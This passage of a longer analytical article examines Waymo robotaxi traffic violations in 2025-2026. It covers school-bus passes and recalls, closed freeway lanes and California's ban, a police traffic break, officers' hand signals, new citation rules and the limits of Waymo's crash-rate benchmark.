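American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. In autumn 2025, Waymos repeatedly drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed one going around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 illegal passes that school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of at least six, according to CBS figures in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. BGR's *Waymo Issued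 A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in one case a student was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With that method, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

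The maneuver was therefore meant to be considerate. Moving out of a bus's way is appropriate in almost every other situation, and the features behind it had not caused this problem before. The fault appeared when engineers changed separate software that interprets other vehicles' intentions. Nobody had to decide that passing a school bus was acceptable, whereas Tesla's rolling stops required someone to make that kind of decision.

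Waymo's engineers traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and carried on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo learned of 12 citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November, but of no collisions. By 17 November it had updated the software on all affected cars so that they no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December the company's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

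A comparison with human drivers can show whether the cars added to the danger overall, but it is a poor guide to how the cars should drive. Many people pass stopped school buses, but doing so breaks a rule that children learn to rely on when they cross the road. Going around a delivery truck is different because other road users expect it.

In its investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo about any pass made while a bus's stop arm was out, and also about passes made while a bus was preparing to load or unload, for example when the arm was just beginning to move. A careful driver notices that movement and brakes before the arm is fully extended, so the agency was asking whether the software could anticipate the stop signal as well as respond to it.

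Austin's school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had told it a fix was in place, BGR reports. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the date Waymo gave for finishing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

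The update may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the agency's review continued for most of the following year, so the later period could contain more incidents even if each car made fewer mistakes. The public can't check this because NHTSA has not disclosed the total. Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. But cars must obey the school-bus rule every time, so partial improvement earns little credit, and the query may still show that the later incidents had a different cause.

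### When there is no driver to cite

A year later, the San Bruno officers could have sent the company behind the car a notice of noncompliance. A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed Californian police to do this since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes the regulations that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued in April to accompany the law.

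A notice to the manufacturer differs from an ordinary ticket because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. If 20 Waymos make the same illegal U-turn, police have found one shared fault rather than the separate mistakes of 20 drivers. The DMV can use that information to restrict the company's permit. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a business of Waymo's size, but losing access to a kind of road would.

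The regulations also let emergency officials instruct AVs electronically, without hand signals. An official can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company must direct its cars to comply within two minutes. Cars inside the boundary must leave and others may not enter, according to the DMV's account in Sierra Daily News. If its cars don't comply, the company risks having its permit restricted or suspended. Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, welcomed the rules as a workable path to deployment.

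This means the car doesn't have to interpret a stranger's gestures, but it works better for a burning building than for a brief hazard on a motorway. A patrol car may have finished clearing debris by the time an officer has defined the area and the company has relayed it.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in late 2025 and withdrew from freeways twice within a year. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events reported in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

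| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decided on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo began returning to freeways with new software |
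| 1 October to 6 November | Waymos entered closed lanes in eight incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The ban became public, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo returned to freeways so gradually that Holt (2026) was still reporting it as news on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

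Cones and ramp-closure signs are formal signals that a lane or ramp is closed, and the workers behind them depend on drivers obeying them. Waymo said that in some of the spring incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, since in both cases the software prioritised the wrong one of two reasonable aims. Waymo's correction was also similar. Its engineers changed the software to give construction zones more weight against other hazards, and to slow the car when it might be in one.

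Ludwick was also defending this kind of weighing when he spoke of common-sense decisions that involve trade-offs. It works well when a car is behind a delivery truck. It is riskier when the car should override an aim that is strong in nearly every other situation, such as avoiding a hazard at freeway speed. A car that stopped in a live lane whenever it was unsure would cause crashes of its own, as the Waymo that halted near the Golden Gate Bridge did.

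On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Jonathan Groveman, the DMV's spokesman, said that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He said the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after 18 May. The department's stated reasons do not include assertive driving.

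Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. They were rare as a share of all trips. Waymo reported 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, when it provided nearly three million trips at a rate of over half a million a week. But most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, and Waymo has not published how often its cars drove into a closed lane when they met one. The company reported no collisions or injuries.

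To return to freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there. When Rivers reported on Waymo's second recall on 30 November, it had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways. Passengers' trips are slower and more expensive as a result, because routes on local roads are longer.

### The police line on I-280

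The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, California Highway Patrol officers hold all traffic behind their patrol cars, often by weaving slowly across the lanes with their lights on, while someone clears a hazard ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video taken by a passenger in the front row of waiting cars. The Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved to close the gap, and the Waymo eventually settled back into the line. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder.

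Google taught its cars to edge forward at four-way stops and watch for a response, which is sensible when the other driver is a private motorist with no better claim to go next. However, a patrol car that is holding back traffic is not inviting other cars to pass through the space beside it. Video can't show what the software was calculating, but the car's movements looked like those of a driver trying to negotiate with people who were not open to it.

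Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, uses the episode to argue that driving is a social behaviour as much as a matter of rules. His first traffic break after moving to California confused him, but he knew from common sense to stay behind an officer who was swerving with lights flashing. He has a point about how people cope with something new, but he is less convincing when he suggests that no rule covers the situation. The DMV's handbook for learners describes traffic breaks and tells drivers not to try to pass the patrol car, so a Waymo should have been prepared for one. The difficulty is recognising a traffic break on the road, because the instruction comes from the way a car moves rather than from a sign or signal.

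The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, and Potter found no report of a citation. California's new power to send the company a notice had taken effect four months earlier.

### Following an officer's hand

Waymo's other November recall concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

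A person who sees an officer hold up a hand, then loses sight of the officer behind a van, assumes that the officer is still there and the order still stands. Software that responds only to what its sensors detect at that moment would go back to following the traffic light or the usual order of crossing. An Austin crash in May 2026 may have involved a similar problem. A Waymo stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove into the junction at low speed, where it and a passenger car collided. Waiting for a gap is right at an ordinary junction, but here the officers were deciding who went. The crash report filed with NHTSA records damage but no injuries, and no public information links the crash to the recall.

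A car that obeys gestures can also be exploited. Hogan asks what a Waymo should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. If the car obeys anyone in a bright jacket, a prankster can direct it into danger or keep it from moving. If it requires proof of authority, it will ignore a road worker or a helpful bystander at the scene of an accident. Human drivers decide whom to obey by looking at uniforms, parked patrol cars and how everyone else at the junction behaves. A cautious car could stop for almost anyone who tells it to, but go through a red light only when it has good grounds to trust the person directing it, because a false order to go can cause a crash rather than just a delay.

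### The crash record

Waymo usually responds to criticism of its driving by citing its crash record. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark.

The benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's researchers build it from police crash records and estimates of total traffic. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those where its car is hit from behind at a red light. They also raise the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The adjustment is reasonable. Without it, the human rate would be 32% lower, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

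Waymo chooses the benchmark and runs the comparison, which is one reason for caution. Human averages also include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating the average is a lower standard than matching a sober, attentive driver in a new one. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so at that rate only about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has covered. Teoh and colleagues' independent study also favoured Waymo on crashes from behind, though not conclusively.

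Koopman and Widen raise a different objection in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that low average risk is not enough to make a driverless vehicle safe, because it must also respect legal and ethical constraints. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or either series of closed-lane incidents in 2025 and 2026, so the 82% figure does not reflect them. A fleet could pass a stopped school bus every week and keep an excellent crash record until it hit a child.

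A Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have opened inquiries. When children are walking to school, many people drive more cautiously than the law requires, staying well below the speed limit. An AV that copied only the habits that save time would not do this.

### Has assertive driving made a difference?

The crash figures are rough evidence that Waymo's new style has not made its cars more dangerous overall. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles. The later figure was 95% fewer over about 270 million miles. If the two figures are comparable, Waymo's crash rate was 9% of the human rate over the first 100 million miles and 5% over the whole distance. The rate over the last 170 million miles would then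 be (270 × 5 − 100 × 9) ÷ 170, or about 3% of the human rate.

The rate of serious crashes seems to have fallen while the cars were driving more assertively, but the two may be unrelated. Waymo also changed much else in the software, moved into new cities and adjusted its benchmark to match them. Serious crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer would change the result. The company's average also doesn't show whether risk has shifted from one group to another, for example from passengers in cars behind a hesitant Waymo to pedestrians in front of an assertive one.

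The public evidence on delays is anecdotal. Jeffries's trips downtown have improved, but Potter mentions another passenger who spent 50 minutes stuck behind a cluster of Waymos. Ludwick gave Bindley no measurements of how much the passive cars had delayed traffic or how much the assertive ones had improved it.

There is no direct evidence on exploitation either. The studies by Huang and by Rahmani used recordings made well before the change. Comparing Waymo's cars before and after the change would be a better test than Rahmani's comparison with Lyft.

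Waymo could run that test with data it already has. It installed the school-bus correction gradually over 12 days, so cars with old and new software were driving on the same streets at the same time. If it releases a more assertive version in the same way, its engineers can compare how long each group of cars waits at four-way stops, how often another driver takes the Waymo's turn, and how often a pedestrian has to step back. Other drivers can't tell which version a car is running, so any difference in the first few days would come from how the cars drive. A change in drivers' expectations would take longer to appear, and by then the whole fleet would have the new software. To detect that change, Waymo would have to leave one city on the old version for some months while it updated a similar one.
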